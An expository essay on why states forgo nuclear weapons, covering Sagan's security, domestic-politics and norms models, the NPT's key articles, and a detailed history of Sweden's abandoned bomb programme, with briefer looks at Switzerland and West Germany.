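# Why states forgo nuclear weapons: norms, security and domestic politics

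## What it means to forgo nuclear weapons, and three kinds of explanation

A state shows nuclear restraint when it could build nuclear weapons but either does not try to or stops short of building them. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Many more could have built them. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) cited an estimate that about thirty countries already had the industry and expertise to build one in a crash programme.

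Many governments went beyond having the means to build nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted thirty-one countries that had at least explored a weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten of those ended up with deliverable weapons, including South Africa, which later destroyed its arsenal. The other fourteen never started a programme, and seven started one without getting a weapon.

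Political scientists still disagree about why so many states stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. Some emphasize foreign threats, while others emphasize domestic politics or shared ideas about what a respectable state does. To compare these explanations, we first need to know what building a bomb involves and what counts as having tried to build one.

### What a bomb requires

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material (material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), a design that brings the material together fast enough, and an aircraft or missile to carry it. The material is the hardest of these to obtain, and there are two ways to produce it.

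Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, where it has formed from some of the uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, assumes that a first bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

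Plants that can produce such amounts cost a great deal, take years to build and are hard to hide. Designing a bomb is easier, at least with uranium. The United States was confident enough in its uranium bomb to drop it on Hiroshima without testing it first. A plutonium bomb needs a more difficult design, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides at once.

Some states that appear to have shown restraint were simply unable to get the material for a nuclear weapon. Egypt had nuclear ambitions in the late 1950s and 1960s, but Jo and Gartzke's (2006) *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* records no Egyptian weapons programme because the country never got the large reactors it needed to make plutonium.

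The same plants can also serve civilian and military programs. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel has already done more than half the work needed to enrich it to weapons grade. A government can therefore come close to a bomb without deciding to build one, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has decided.

### Stages on the way, and places to stop

Researchers who compare cases usually sort them by stage. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset with three stages on the path to a weapon. In their introduction to a later collection of studies, Gartzke and Kroenig treat exploring, pursuing, acquiring and possessing as the standard measures. Broadly, a state explores when its government seriously considers a bomb, for instance by ordering a study of cost and feasibility. It pursues when the leadership decides to work towards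 a weapon and starts spending on things that have little other use. It acquires when it first has a weapon it could explode.

The boundaries are less clear than they look. Jo and Gartzke date a programme from the year the country's highest decision-maker authorised it, which works well enough for governments with open records. For secret programmes, they use the year nuclear activity visibly rose. Under that rule, Iran's weapons programme began in 1974, when it set up an atomic energy organisation and signed a ten-year contract for American fuel, although a civilian programme would have begun in much the same way. Their entry for Yugoslavia gives the starting year as 1948 in the heading but 1953 in the explanation underneath. Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948, so the choice of date determines whether the programme began at the same time as the Soviet threat or five years later.

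India is hard to classify for a different reason. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke count it as a nuclear state only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. On their reading, India refrained from building nuclear weapons for fourteen years after showing that it could.

This kind of capability is called latency. In *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, the report of a 2014 workshop, Pilat describes it as having many or all of the technologies, materials and skills for a weapon "without full operational weaponization". Japan, the standard example, has enrichment and reprocessing technology and tonnes of separated plutonium but no weapons programme. Latency becomes hedging when a government deliberately stays within fairly short reach of a bomb without building one. Analysts often cite Iran as an example, because it began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021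 while denying that it wanted a weapon.

Restraint and reversal describe what a state does. A state practises restraint when it could pursue nuclear weapons but does not. Belgium, for example, was capable of a nuclear programme and faced the Soviet Union across a divided Europe, but built no weapons. Reversal means giving up a programme under way or weapons in hand, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six bombs. One state can fit several of these descriptions at different times, and a state that gives up its programme usually stays latent because its engineers retain their knowledge.

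Hedging is the hardest case to classify. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) places it between pursuit and rollback and uses it to help explain why the dozens of nuclear states feared in the 1960s never appeared. Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) instead lists it among four strategies for getting the bomb. The same centrifuge hall can therefore count as evidence of restraint in one study and of proliferation in another. A state may also hedge without planning to go on to build the bomb or give it up. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024), Ford thinks that countries do seem to gain some deterrent power just from being close to having a bomb, though he finds the concept of latency slippery.

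### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Since 1970 most of these choices have had a legal side. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. A few of the treaty's eleven articles matter here.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

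Under Article I, the five nuclear states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear state make or get them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Neither article stops a nuclear state from promising to defend an ally with its own weapons, so the American alliances could continue as before. Whether a nuclear state may also keep weapons on an ally's soil for joint use is a legal problem that Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, calls intractable.

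Article III obliges the non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, under which the IAEA accounts for and inspects the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities to check that none goes into weapons. The five have no such obligation. Article IV affirms every member's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and nothing in the treaty forbids enrichment or reprocessing under safeguards. A member can therefore become latent without breaking the treaty. Sagan thought that the treaty even encouraged this, because it promoted power reactors in exchange for inspections.

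In Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline and requires no particular result. Many non-nuclear members still regard it as half of a bargain in which they gave up the bomb and the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to work towards doing the same.

A member may also leave the NPT under Article X if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, but it must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council and state what the events are. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace most of this wording to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere; the NPT's drafters added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons. In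 May 1995 the members agreed to keep the treaty in force indefinitely.

### Three models

Sagan's article sorted explanations of nuclear decisions into three models, a word he used loosely, and most later work still argues with them.

On the security model, states seek the bomb when they face a grave threat that they cannot meet otherwise. The model draws on realism, the school of international relations that starts from the absence of any authority above states. When a rival gets the bomb, a strong state builds its own. A weaker one finds a nuclear ally and relies on extended deterrence (the "nuclear umbrella"), the ally's promise to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary, though it cannot be sure that the ally would risk its own cities. Each new arsenal alarms another neighbour, or, as the American secretary of state George Shultz put it, "Proliferation begets proliferation." Restraint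 requires no separate explanation in this model, because states forgo the bomb when the threat is absent, has faded, or is deterred by an ally.

In the domestic politics model, nuclear decisions depend on who inside the state gains or loses from them. A weapons programme brings money and prestige to the atomic energy establishment and perhaps to one branch of the armed forces, and it can win votes for politicians, while other groups pay for it. Scientists with an exciting project look for military sponsors, together they lobby ministers, and all of them have reason to play up foreign dangers. Sagan calls such programmes "solutions looking for a problem". They end when the coalition behind them loses, often because a new government takes office and can blame the old one for the expense. Sagan admits that the model has a serious gap, because nobody has a developed theory of when such coalitions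 form or when they win. Without one, it is too easy to explain any outcome afterwards by finding a faction that wanted it.

In the norms model, governments act on shared beliefs about what a legitimate, modern state does. Sagan compares nuclear weapons to national airlines, which very poor countries set up because a proper country is supposed to have one. In the 1960s, a nuclear test admitted a state to a club that others admired. By the 1990s, he argues, states gained prestige by joining the NPT instead. The model allows for norms that spread for reasons other than their merits. The great powers pushed the rule against new arsenals because it suited them, but in this model the rule then shaped people's expectations, including those of the great powers themselves.

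A historian with good enough records could tell these accounts apart, because each implies something different about how a government would decide to build nuclear weapons or to stop.

| What to look for | Security model | Domestic politics model | Norms model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A programme starts soon after a new threat and ends after the threat fades or an ally offers credible protection | Decisions follow elections, coups, new leaders and budget fights | Decisions follow changes in what other states regard as respectable |
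| Who takes part | The head of government with the defence and foreign ministries and military planners | The atomic agency, its scientists, party leaders and the treasury; the generals may hear of it late | Leaders and diplomats concerned with the country's standing, sometimes under pressure from citizens' movements |
| Arguments in private | Enemy forces, war plans, whether the ally would keep its word | Money, votes, careers, who would control the weapon | What kind of country this is, what it has promised, how others would see it |
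| When threats change | Policy changes too | Little changes unless the threat shifts power between factions | Restraint outlasts a rise in the threat, at least for a time |

Timing is the easiest of these to establish but the least conclusive. Wars, changes of government and treaties often come close together, and when they do, the date of a decision is consistent with any of the models.

Some motives fit more than one kind of explanation. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, distinguish the security of a country from the security of its leaders. A dictator may want a bomb to deter foreign powers from overthrowing him. The threat is foreign, as in the security model, but he is protecting his own hold on power, which is a matter of domestic politics.

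### Why the evidence is hard to read

When leaders explain their nuclear decisions in public, they nearly always appeal to the national interest. Sagan distrusts these explanations because leaders have a stake in showing that they served that interest. They are unlikely to admit that a weapons program was started to give the atomic agency work. Their explanations for giving up weapons call for the same suspicion, since a president who stops a program because an ally has threatened to cut off aid will prefer to talk about peace. Scholars compound the problem by working backwards from the decision to the threat, or the easing of a threat, that "must" have produced it.

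Minutes, cables and diaries are better evidence, because their writers had less of an audience in mind, but they are scarce. Levite (2019) warns that without high-quality primary data the study of nuclear reversal loses much of its value for both research and policy. Even people present when a decision is made may not know the reasons for it. When Indira Gandhi approved India's 1974 test, according to Sagan, she asked no questions and gave no reasons at the critical secret meetings, and scientists who had pressed for the test later conceded that her motives could not be known.

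Sagan leans towards domestic politics in India's case, partly because the defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision only ten days before the explosion, without having been consulted. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, uses the security model to explain the same decade. Drawing on Sumit Ganguly's work, he stresses that India had asked the superpowers for protection against a nuclear China and failed to get it. Sagan knew of those requests but thought them too half-hearted to count. They agree on most of the events but disagree about how hard a frightened government would have tried to get protection.

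Guarantees raise this difficulty everywhere. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, code allied protection as part of a state's strategic environment, along with its enemies and its relative power. A state that stops pursuing nuclear weapons while under an ally's protection therefore supports the security model more or less by definition. But a guarantee also brings bases, equipment and joint commands, and it strengthens the officers and ministers whose careers depend on the alliance against those who want a national bomb. Over time, it may also lead a country to see itself as a loyal non-nuclear ally. Gartzke and Kroenig report a statistical finding that guarantees reduce the incentive to develop independent nuclear capabilities, but any of these mechanisms would produce the same result.

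A threat to withdraw a security guarantee is no easier to assign to one kind of explanation. In alliance coercion, a protector threatens to withdraw its protection or aid unless the ally stops its nuclear programme. If the ally gives in, a realist can say that losing protection would have left it exposed to its enemy during the years before it could build a bomb. Someone who favours a domestic explanation can argue that the threat frightened exporters, borrowers and generals who relied on foreign equipment, and that they turned against the programme. An advocate of norms can add that the protector was able to make the threat effective, and get other governments to join in, because a shared rule already prohibited the programme. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence of who in the government changed sides and what they were afraid of losing.

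Sagan set out how each model explains the NPT. For realists, the treaty solves a collective action problem. Every state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but would rather the region had no nuclear powers than several. Without a treaty, each has reason to build a bomb in case the others do. Inspections and the notice period for withdrawal make it harder to build one quickly in secret, so each state can hold back with some confidence that it would detect a rival's program in time. In the domestic politics model, the treaty creates jobs for officials who then have a professional stake in keeping it, puts the country's own atomic agency under outside inspection, and gives campaigners a commitment to cite. In the norms model, the treaty changed what testing or possessing nuclear weapons signifies.

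These accounts disagree about how much Article VI matters. If the security model is right, disarmament by the five nuclear powers should make almost no difference to other states, since slow progress on it does not change the threats they face. Sagan describes the article, on this view, as one of the "sops to public opinion". On the domestic model, each new American or Russian warhead programme gives advocates of the bomb in other countries an argument. On the norms model, each programme weakens the rule itself, but slowly, because beliefs about proper conduct change slowly and a government that had stopped believing in the rule might still follow it for years.

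## 1945–1968: the expected spread and Sweden's decision against the bomb

In the 1950s and early 1960s, most people who studied nuclear weapons expected them to spread to many countries. Moeed Yusuf later surveyed forecasts from 1949 to 1964, both classified and academic, and found that an overwhelming majority treated the spread as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had so far "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. Carl Robichaud cites both Yusuf's survey and Healey's remark in an essay for Asterisk.

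In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many more to follow, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. A month later Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Of the eight states, only China and Israel had weapons by the end of 1973. India and South Africa built them later, and the other four never did.

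These forecasters reasoned mainly from capability. Reactors and plants that could make bomb fuel were spreading, partly through Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the forecasters expected governments to use them to build weapons. American intelligence analysts also worried that one country's bomb would prompt others to build their own. In *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, an estimate from the early 1960s, they assessed separately the possible effects of a Chinese bomb, an Israeli bomb and the French programme. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* (Egeland 2021) argues that forecasts based on broad realist theory have always overestimated how much states want nuclear weapons.

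Some American officials were already considering more than whether a state was able to build a bomb. In November 1964, a month after China's first test, Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, wrote a memorandum titled *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (Rostow, 1964). He called the decision to build a bomb "a complex politico-military calculus" and wanted the United States to work on the specific factors that mattered in each capital. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which President Johnson set up after the Chinese test, thought that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread. But it doubted that other states would abstain indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race.

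Sweden was a reasonable choice for McNamara's list. It had uranium, reactors, an aircraft industry and more than seventeen years of weapons research, and its military planners wanted the bomb. But its prime minister, Tage Erlander, had privately turned against the idea two years before McNamara wrote.

### A weapons option inside a power programme

The Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA) was four months old when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Eleven days later, the Supreme Commander's representative on its council asked what it could find out about the new weapon. The historian Thomas Jonter reconstructed the work that followed from FOA's declassified files for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, which wanted to show the IAEA that all such research had ended. According to his *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), FOA mainly wanted to learn how to protect the country against nuclear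 attack, but its researchers were interested from the start in making a bomb.

In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for power and get plutonium as a by-product. This reversed the American approach, which had started with plutonium for bombs and led to civilian power as a by-product. In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop civilian nuclear energy. In 1949 FOA and the company agreed to share their results. FOA would study weapons, while Atomenergi would produce uranium and build the reactors.

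This plan determined the type of reactor. A reactor that uses heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) to slow its neutrons can run on natural uranium, which Sweden could extract from its own low-grade shale. Sweden would then not need enriched uranium from the United States, which came with conditions against military use. If the operators changed the fuel often enough, the reactor would also produce plutonium good enough for weapons. But Sweden would need tens of tonnes of heavy water, which it hoped to buy from Norway without inspections, and a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium.

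FOA and the military staff returned to the question every few years. Jonter gives their estimates, which cover different things and so are only roughly comparable:

| Year | Plan | Cost in million kronor | First weapon expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 5–10 bombs a year | 450 | About 1956, probably later |
| 1955 | 5 bombs a year | 350 to build, 45 a year to run | 1963–1965 |
| 1958 | Research leading to a prototype | 120 over 1959–1965 | 1966 |
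| 1962 | 100 tactical weapons with aircraft, missiles or submarines to carry them | 1,115–1,988 | 1972 |
| 1965 | 100 weapons with carriers, testing and development | 1,950 | 5.5 years after a decision |

A Swedish bomb was about as far off in 1962 as it had been in 1948, even though scientists had learned a great deal by then. The early estimates assumed that work on a weapon would begin at once, but by 1962 planners were tying that work to a civilian nuclear programme that kept falling behind schedule.

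Jonter argues that Sweden acquired a latent capacity to build nuclear weapons in 1955, two years before the date given by the political scientist Stephen Meyer in a standard work on proliferation. By 1955 FOA knew what a plutonium bomb required and roughly what it would cost. But Jonter's date depends on a generous definition of latent capacity. In its 1955 study, FOA estimated that a first weapon would take eight to ten years, or perhaps six at full speed, while Meyer allowed up to six years for a country with no nuclear industry.

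### The Social Democrats divide

Few people outside a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed a Swedish bomb until 1954, when the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, argued for one in a public defence report. He wanted nuclear weapons mainly to use against an invasion force, and secondarily as a deterrent. Jonter's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019) describes how the parties then had to choose sides. The Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals leaned that way without committing themselves, the Centre Party had no position, and the governing Social Democrats were divided.

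Erlander led that party and had been prime minister since 1946. He had studied physics at university, read scientific papers on nuclear research and discussed it with Niels Bohr, and at first he favoured a Swedish bomb. The strongest opposition came from the Federation of Social Democratic Women under Inga Thorsson. In February 1956 Erlander asked the party's board to postpone the decision. He argued that Sweden did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a decision to build would complicate the disarmament talks between the superpowers and probably lead other states to follow. The board agreed to wait until 1958. Thorsson and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström walked out in protest.

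The delay let supporters of the bomb continue technical preparations and gave opponents time to organise. A national campaign grew out of a 1958 petition signed by 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders. It recruited across a fairly wide political range and barred communists from speaking for it, so that its critics could not dismiss it as a Soviet front. Trade unions, churches and temperance societies also came out against the bomb. Between 1954 and 1959, Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question.

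In July 1958 FOA offered the government two research programmes. The "device programme" would prepare for making weapons, and the "protection programme" would study how to defend against them. Parliament chose protection, and the government presented the choice as a postponement rather than a refusal. The programmes were similar in size. The device programme would have employed 395 people and cost about 120 million kronor, while the protection programme required 283 people and 100 million. Even the protection programme included making plutonium, though it need not be weapons-grade. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that a final decision was premature. The Conservatives still said they wanted tactical nuclear weapons but did not press for a decision.

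Public opinion then turned sharply against a Swedish bomb. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes supported one, 36 percent opposed it and 24 percent were unsure. By 1965, 17 percent supported it, 69 percent opposed it and 14 percent were unsure.

### What "protection" research covered

Swedes later argued over whether FOA had respected the 1958 decision. In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson alleged that a few ministers, officers and researchers had misled the public, parliament and part of the government. He claimed that by 1965 Sweden could have had its first weapon six months after parliament approved it. The government asked Olof Forssberg, the head of the Defence Department's legal secretariat, to investigate. Forssberg concluded in 1987 that FOA had stayed within its rules and that parliament had accepted some work on design. He also confirmed that keeping Sweden free to make its own weapons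 was an important secondary motive for the research until 1968.

Jonter disagrees with both men. He accepts Forssberg's point that parliament never banned every preparation for a bomb, and he notes that its defence committee had the right to see the secret papers. But in 1960 the government forbade FOA to do research aimed at "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons". That spring and summer, at FOA's request, Atomenergi completed studies of a Swedish plutonium factory with detailed costs and staffing. Jonter thinks these studies went beyond what the government allowed, and that ministers used the word "protection" to avoid criticism while design work went on. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped declassify the files, read Jonter's report before publication and did not accept its analysis of the protection research.

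Larsson's estimate of six months is the least credible claim in this dispute. In 1965 the Supreme Commander's own staff estimated the time needed at five and a half years, and Sweden had no reprocessing plant. FOA handled about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all its years of research, while the bomb in its 1955 study needed 6 kilograms. Jonter's argument is stronger than Forssberg's, at least for 1960, because estimating the cost of a factory does little to protect anyone from a bomb.

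If Jonter is right, Sweden kept open the option of building a bomb for another eight years after 1958, with the government's help. From the budget year 1962/63, the instructions to FOA, the defence research institute, no longer included the ban on research aimed at manufacture. Jonter suspects that ministers preferred to say nothing rather than ask parliament for wider permission, which it might well have refused.

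### Cheap uranium and expensive aircraft

Combining the weapons and power programmes had saved money and scarce scientists, but it made the military depend on civilian engineers to keep choosing reactors that also suited weapons production. In 1962 a military study group recommended using Marviken, a planned heavy-water reactor, to make plutonium for 100 tactical weapons. It soon became clear that Marviken would run more cheaply on enriched uranium from the United States, which would bring American inspections. The operators could have switched to Swedish uranium later, but this would have taken time and money, and everyone would have noticed. The power industry would not need a Swedish reprocessing plant for years, since it could use one planned in Belgium. From 1965 Atomenergi developed civilian power without regard to military needs, so a bomb would have required a separate military reactor.

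Swedish scientists wondered whether the United States was keeping uranium cheap to keep Sweden from building a bomb. In January 1963 FOA's Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, about this. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb. Jonter left the question of American motives open in 2001, but by 2019 he described the price cuts as a deliberate measure against proliferation.

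In 1960 President Eisenhower adopted the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia*, under which the United States would sell Sweden modern weapons but no nuclear warheads, and would discourage it from producing its own. American planners thought a Swedish bomb might usefully encourage Denmark and Norway to accept American warheads. Their main military objection was that a slow and costly programme could take money from the conventional forces that made Sweden useful to Western defence.

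Sweden's armed forces were reaching a similar conclusion for their own reasons. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration moved away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with an immediate, overwhelming nuclear strike, and Swedish planners reconsidered how much they needed nuclear weapons. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, while air force officers feared losing funds for their new combat aircraft. The 1962 study group had calculated that 100 weapons would take only about 5 percent of the defence budget between 1965 and 1975, and saw no risk of serious cuts elsewhere. Evidently many officers did not believe this, or thought the cuts would fall on their own service.

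In 1965 Torsten Rapp, Supreme Commander from 1961 to 1970, called the bomb a political question and did not ask for nuclear weapons. The military still had some interest in them. At meetings that year, senior officers proposed spending 50 million kronor on project planning and on stocks of heavy water and uranium, so that Sweden could build a bomb quickly if it decided to. Rapp kept seeking money for nuclear weapons research in the mid-1960s, according to the American intelligence reports discussed in the National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?* (2016). Erlander kept putting off a decision on the funding.

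In the 1966 budget, the government finally refused to fund research in line with the Supreme Commander's plan. FOA had asked for 6 million kronor for this research but received 3 million for other defence studies. Jonter regards this as the practical end of Sweden's plans for a bomb, because FOA could no longer make the preparations that would have kept the cost and delay tolerable.

### The treaty and the end of the research

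By this time the superpowers were negotiating a treaty that would make such refusals permanent. In 1961 the UN General Assembly had adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement that would bar nuclear states from handing over their weapons and other states from acquiring any. The main obstacle was an American plan for a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries. The Soviet Union objected that the fleet might give West Germany some control over the weapons. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) dates the superpowers' agreement on NATO nuclear sharing and the treaty to 1964–1966. Serious talks began in Geneva in 1965, the two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the NPT opened for signature in July 1968.

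Sweden joined the Geneva disarmament committee in 1962, and the diplomat and sociologist Alva Myrdal led its work there. By 1966 some of FOA's nuclear weapons experts were advising the Swedish delegation. The 1968 defence bill stated that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970.

FOA ended its design work gradually. It moved staff and equipment into materials research, converted its nuclear chemistry department in 1970 and had closed its plutonium laboratory by 1972. The department that had worked on nuclear weapons continued to study protection against them, and its share of FOA's budget fell from 22 to 15 percent in about three years. Many of the scientists later worked on disarmament. Because they had other work to move to, FOA's researchers had less reason to lobby for the weapons programme than the domestic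 politics model would suggest, which probably made the programme easier to close.

### What Stockholm expected from Washington

Sweden lay across the Baltic from a nuclear-armed Soviet Union and belonged to no alliance. Under the security model, it should have been among the states most likely to build a bomb, unless it had protection it did not acknowledge. Evidence of such protection emerged after the Cold War, much of it in *Had There Been a War* (1994), the report of Sweden's official Commission on Neutrality Policy.

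Erlander's government knew about some of the early contacts with the West. In 1949 the cabinet approved limited cooperation with Denmark and Norway on communications and air surveillance. In 1951, with Erlander's consent, Defence Minister Allan Vougt sent the British government a memorandum on Sweden's forces and war planning. Erlander said publicly in 1959 that neutrality ruled out any preparations for military cooperation with members of an alliance.

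Opposition leaders also knew something about the help Sweden could expect from the West. In the spring of 1953 the military command told several ministers and the leaders of the non-socialist parties that this help would consist mainly of strategic bombing in a major war. In 1956 a defence committee that included the Conservative leader Jarl Hjalmarson and the Liberal leader Bertil Ohlin received a memorandum that described Western atomic strikes on ships gathering for an invasion of Sweden as one form of help. The committee's published report left out any discussion of outside help.

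In *Life-Line Lost*, Dalsjö writes that an inner cabinet authorised covert preparations for wartime cooperation and that wide-ranging arrangements followed in the 1950s and 1960s. The Commission on Neutrality Policy describes more modest arrangements. It found a telex link to the US Air Force in Germany and about thirty officers with secret wartime liaison duties, many of whom had not heard of their assignment. It found no preparations for joint operations in the war plans. But the Commission had seen few American documents from the late 1950s and the 1960s because many were still secret.

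None of this amounted to a guarantee. Under its 1960 policy, the United States was to be ready to help Sweden resist a Soviet attack, through NATO or the UN if Sweden alone was the target. The policy statement does not mention defending Sweden with nuclear weapons. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government it was ready to help. He thinks that Swedish commanders noticed the friendlier American attitude and concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden, which made it easier for them and for the Conservatives to give up the bomb. The Warsaw Institute goes further, arguing that the government itself assumed it had nuclear protection. The defence committee behind the 1968 decision reasoned in much the same way when it recommended against a Swedish bomb, adding that anyone attacking Sweden would still have to reckon with nuclear weapons.

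The timing is hard to explain by protection alone. In 1953, a year before Swedlund publicly asked for nuclear weapons, Swedish leaders already expected Western help in the form of bombing. His 1954 report said that Sweden could not resist a great power for long without outside help. The classified version warned that help other than bombing would come late, so a Swedish bomb could have been meant to hold off an invasion until that help arrived. By the 1960s Sweden had American missiles and better contacts in Washington, and relations between the superpowers were improving. These changes may explain why officers gave up their demand for the bomb more readily than they would have in 1954. They explain less about Erlander, who had begun to doubt the case for a bomb by 1957, before most of these changes had happened.

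Erlander's reasons concerned security. In 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce both national and international security. His argument that a small state under threat might be safer without a bomb differs from the security model's usual account of restraint.

Dalsjö (2013), in *The hidden rationality of Sweden's policy of neutrality during the Cold War*, describes a related dispute over neutrality. The dominant view is that neutrality was meant to reduce tension and keep Sweden out of a major war. Dissenters think it served peacetime purposes, including domestic political ones, and would have failed once war began. If Sweden's leaders privately shared the dissenters' view, they expected to fight on the Western side, and a national bomb would have mattered less to them than their public doctrine implied.

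### Whether norms caused the decision

The Swedish campaign against the bomb began before there was much of an international rule against nuclear weapons. Thorsson walked out in 1956, five years before the Irish resolution and twelve before the NPT. Her women's federation belonged to the party's pacifist wing, which opposed any expansion of the armed forces. The federation's beliefs mattered because Erlander could not ignore it without splitting his party. This fits the domestic politics model fairly well, although the usual pattern involves a change of government. In Sweden, the prime minister who had once favoured the bomb stayed in office and closed the programme himself.

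Ideas about other states' behaviour entered the argument early. Erlander said in 1956 that a Swedish bomb would encourage further spread. Even the officers and experts who recommended nuclear weapons in 1962 wrote that Sweden should stop its preparations and destroy the plants if states agreed to ban such weapons. No binding rule yet existed, so they treated a ban as a possibility. For four years after Myrdal began work in Geneva, Sweden argued for disarmament abroad while FOA kept the option open at home. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the government already thought the bomb illegitimate.

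In *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, Jonter (2010) listed four reasons for Sweden's decision against the bomb: public opposition, the conflict between civilian and military nuclear goals, American policy and stronger international norms. His 2019 summary keeps the first three but omits norms, and adds that Sweden would hardly have reversed course without Erlander's skilful management.

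The later version fits the dates better. Parliament refused the money in 1966, two years before the NPT opened for signature, so the treaty confirmed a decision that Sweden had in practice already taken. The norm probably had more influence afterwards, because a country that lectured the superpowers on disarmament would have found it very embarrassing to restart a weapons programme. Jonter reports the political scientist Stefan Lindström's view that Sweden's role as a disarmament negotiator even made it tactless to mention that the Social Democrats had once supported a Swedish bomb.

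Erlander handled the question largely by postponing a decision. Each delay gave campaigners time to win over the public, engineers time to choose American fuel and generals time to find other uses for the money. He could not have known in 1956 that all this would happen, and for some years the delay also helped the scientists who were preparing a bomb. A prime minister who wanted the weapon could probably have started a purely military programme in the late 1950s, when the public was evenly divided and most senior officers were in favour.

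### Switzerland

Like Sweden, Switzerland was neutral, rich and technically able to start a weapons programme, but it took longer to give up the option. In July 1958, the month of the Swedish compromise, the Swiss government declared that its army should have nuclear weapons if it needed them for defence. Opponents of nuclear weapons forced a referendum in 1962 on a constitutional ban, and almost two-thirds of voters rejected it. Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1977, and it kept a small official committee studying the nuclear option until 1988.

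The Swiss government never began to build a weapon either, even though opponents of the bomb had lost a referendum, so a strong protest movement was not necessary to prevent one. The two states differed in how openly and how soon they settled the question. Sweden was closer to Soviet territory but ratified the treaty seven years before Switzerland, whereas a comparison of threats alone would predict that Switzerland would ratify first. Sweden's stronger protest movement, and the governing party's need to accommodate it, explain the difference more easily.

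## 1957–1988: US pressure on West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan

Unlike Sweden and Switzerland, which gave up the bomb even though no treaty obliged anyone to defend them, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan each had a defence treaty with the United States and hosted American troops and nuclear weapons. All three still looked for ways to get their own bomb. Twelve of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to figures from the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy cited by Miller (2016) in *Article Review 50*.

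West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan were interested in nuclear weapons even though the United States had promised to protect them, which suggests that an ally's promise cannot simply replace a bomb. They gave up their efforts after the United States added threats to its promises. South Korea is the best case for studying how the threats worked, because historians have many of the American cables and some of the Korean foreign ministry's files.

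### West Germany's path to the treaty

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on German territory, as part of the settlement that let West Germany rearm and join NATO. The promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere. In 1957 his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, began secret talks with France and Italy about producing nuclear weapons jointly. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement when he returned to power in France the next year.

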